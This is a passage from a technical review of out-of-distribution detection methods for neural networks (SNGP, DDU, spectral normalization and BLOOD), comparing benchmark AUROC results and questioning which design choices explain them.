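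SNGP also improved the language model BERT, which Liu and colleagues trained to recognize 150 kinds of request to a chatbot. AUROC for detecting requests of any other kind rose from 89.7% to 96.9%. BERT uses GELU and WRN-28-10 uses ReLU, so the method can work with either. But the distance guarantee does not cover BERT, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

### DDU and its LeakyReLU

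Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether the special output layers of DUQ and SNGP are necessary. Their method, DDU, trains a softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization. After training, it fits one normal distribution to the features of each class. The score for a new image with features z is the total density

q(z) = Σ_y π_y · N(z; μ_y, Σ_y)

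where π_y is the share of training images in class y, and μ_y and Σ_y are the mean and covariance of their features. A low density marks the image as unfamiliar.

The table gives AUROC in percent for WRN-28-10, averaged over 25 runs. The softmax column uses the entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when they are nearly equal.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Softmax | SNGP | Density, no spectral normalization | DDU |
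|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 94.4 | 94.0 | 96.1 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.4 | 91.1 | 90.9 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 88.4 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 77.4 | 85.7 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 81.5 | 78.9 | 78.1 | 83.1 |

In the first row, the density score and spectral normalization contribute about equally to DDU's gain over softmax. In the next three rows, most or all of the gain comes from the density score, and normalization adds at most half a point. In the last row, however, normalization adds 5 points, and without it the density score performs worse than softmax.

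Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that sensitivity, which they attribute to the residual connections, matters more than smoothness. Their evidence is that WRN-28-10, which has residual connections, did almost as well without spectral normalization as with it in most of these tests. That suggests normalization adds little, but it does not show that the residual connections are responsible for its performance, because Mukhoti and colleagues did not test the network without those connections. The density score worked much less well in VGG-16, which has no residual connections, but VGG-16 differs from WRN-28-10 in many other ways and was a less accurate classifier.

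DDU's choice of activation function does not fit the idea that smooth activations help OOD detection. To increase sensitivity, Mukhoti and colleagues replaced ReLU with LeakyReLU, using a slope of 0.01 for negative inputs. If a unit's input rises from −3 to −1, ReLU returns 0 both times, while LeakyReLU's output rises from −0.03 to −0.01. LeakyReLU therefore preserves some information about the change, but it is still not smooth, because its derivative jumps by 0.99 at zero. They also changed the shortcuts around some blocks to average neighbouring values instead of dropping most of them. Their ablations do not include the same network with ReLU, so it is unclear how much LeakyReLU contributed.

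GELU and SiLU are less suitable for preserving distances because they fall and then rise, so different inputs can give the same output. SiLU, for example, returns about −0.19 for both −2.5 and −0.5. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) recommends LeakyReLU but also lists softplus and ELU. Softplus and ELU give different outputs for different inputs, but their slopes are only about 0.00005 at an input of −10, so the slopes have no useful lower bound for very negative inputs.

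A smooth activation can also have a slope with a positive lower bound. The slope of 0.01x + 0.99 · ln(1 + eˣ) is continuous and stays between 0.01 and 1, the same range as DDU's LeakyReLU. Training DDU with each function would test fairly directly whether LeakyReLU's corner matters.

### Does the regularization explain the detection?

The limit on the weights is often too weak to guarantee sensitivity. The lower bound requires α below 1, but Mukhoti and colleagues set the limit, c, to 3 in their digit experiments. A limit above 1 can make sense because batch normalization also rescales the values. However, *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) points out that SNGP normalizes only the convolutions, even though batch normalization has its own Lipschitz constant.

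Postels and colleagues tested whether stronger regularization gives better uncertainty estimates. They trained small ReLU networks on MNIST with different strengths of regularization, rotated the test digits, and measured how well the uncertainty separated correct from incorrect predictions. The correlation between regularization strength and the quality of the uncertainty estimates was −0.83 for DUQ, −0.30 for DDU and 0.58 for SNGP, so stronger regularization went with worse estimates for DUQ. They found no strong link between regularization strength and OOD detection.

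Methods that preserve the Euclidean distance between images may be preserving the wrong distance, because it compares images pixel by pixel. Moving a finely striped picture sideways by one pixel can change almost every pixel value without changing what the picture shows, while a small but important object may affect only a few pixels.

DDU also did badly when the images changed but their labels did not. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions was 67.3%, compared with 78.2% for softmax entropy and 83.3% for SNGP. On simulated driving scenes with changing light and rain, DDU's AUROC was 46.7%, which is below chance. Rain can lower the density of an image's features whether or not the classifier still recognizes the road, so a score that detects OOD images well may predict errors poorly.

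Later studies mostly found that the regularization matters little. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that constraints against feature collapse did not consistently improve results. In *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024), an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 94.5% without spectral normalization and 94.1% with it. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) applied DDU to recordings of brain activity and found that normalizing all the convolutional layers instead of only the penultimate one made no significant difference to detection.

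*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) reports a clearer benefit. In a small convolutional network trained on five CIFAR-10 classes, adding spectral normalization and a residual connection raised one detector's score on images of house numbers from 0.544 to 0.628. A detector that did not use labels remained worse than chance on the same images. Because the network had both changes, the gain cannot be attributed to spectral normalization alone.

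Feature collapse may also be avoidable without retraining. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) fits a probability model to an intermediate layer of an ordinary network, where the features have not yet collapsed. This approach matched methods that retrain the network with spectral normalization.

Some compression of the features may help detection. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) argues that compact, well-separated classes generally make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. This is compatible with the concern about feature collapse, because a tight cluster of cat photographs harms detection only if the network maps unfamiliar images there too.

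### BLOOD: smoothness as a detection score

The methods above try to make a network smooth for all inputs. BLOOD (between-layer out-of-distribution detection) instead uses differences in smoothness between inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023), Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues expected a trained transformer to map one layer to the next more smoothly for familiar texts than for unfamiliar ones.

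If h_l is the vector that represents a text at layer l, and f_(l+1) is the function that computes the next layer from it, the score is

φ_l(x) = ‖J_l(h_l)‖_F² = Σᵢ Σⱼ ( ∂(f_(l+1))ᵢ / ∂(h_l)ⱼ )²

J_l is the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives. If each layer had two values and the four derivatives were 2, 0, 1 and 1, the score would be 2² + 0² + 1² + 1² = 6. A high score means that small changes at one layer have large effects on the next, which BLOOD treats as a sign of an unfamiliar text.

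Calculating the full Jacobian takes a lot of computation, so BLOOD estimates the score as the average of (wᵀJv)² over 50 pairs of random vectors w and v. The method needs the model's weights but no training data.

Jelenić and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, on eight text classification tasks and used sentences from a large general collection as the unfamiliar texts. The version of BLOOD that uses only the last transition between layers had a higher AUROC than maximum softmax probability in 12 of 16 comparisons. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the nearest training class, did better than BLOOD in all but one comparison. However, it requires the training data.

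BLOOD's advantage depended on the difficulty of the task. The table gives AUROC in percent for ELECTRA on three tasks and on simplified two-class versions of them.

| Task | Classes | BLOOD | Softmax | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | all | 96.7 | 78.6 | 98.3 |
| Patents | two | 71.7 | 93.2 | 98.8 |
| Product reviews | all | 91.7 | 87.7 | 95.5 |
| Product reviews | two | 90.7 | 96.2 | 93.2 |
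| Film genres | all | 90.6 | 73.8 | 93.0 |
| Film genres | two | 91.4 | 88.0 | 98.3 |

Jelenić and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mainly smooths the mapping for familiar texts. On harder tasks, it may also make the mapping less smooth elsewhere, which would widen the difference that BLOOD measures. On all eight tasks, fine-tuning did change ELECTRA's representations of familiar texts more than those of unfamiliar ones.

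BLOOD did worse than maximum softmax probability on both models when the topics were new but the source was the same. It did better when the task stayed the same but the texts came from another source, with an AUROC of 62.7% against 54.3% on RoBERTa and 59.4% against 43.0% on ELECTRA. BLOOD seems to be more sensitive to a change in style or source than to a new class.

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a later paper, uses second derivatives to score images by curvature in feature space. Partly normalizing feature size improved the separation between familiar and unfamiliar images, but fully normalizing it made their curvatures nearly identical and detection much worse.

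BLOOD measures how smooth a trained network is at a given input, without changing the activation function. RoBERTa and ELECTRA use GELU for both familiar and unfamiliar texts, so the differences in score come from the learned weights and the texts. These experiments cannot show whether BLOOD would work better or worse with ReLU.
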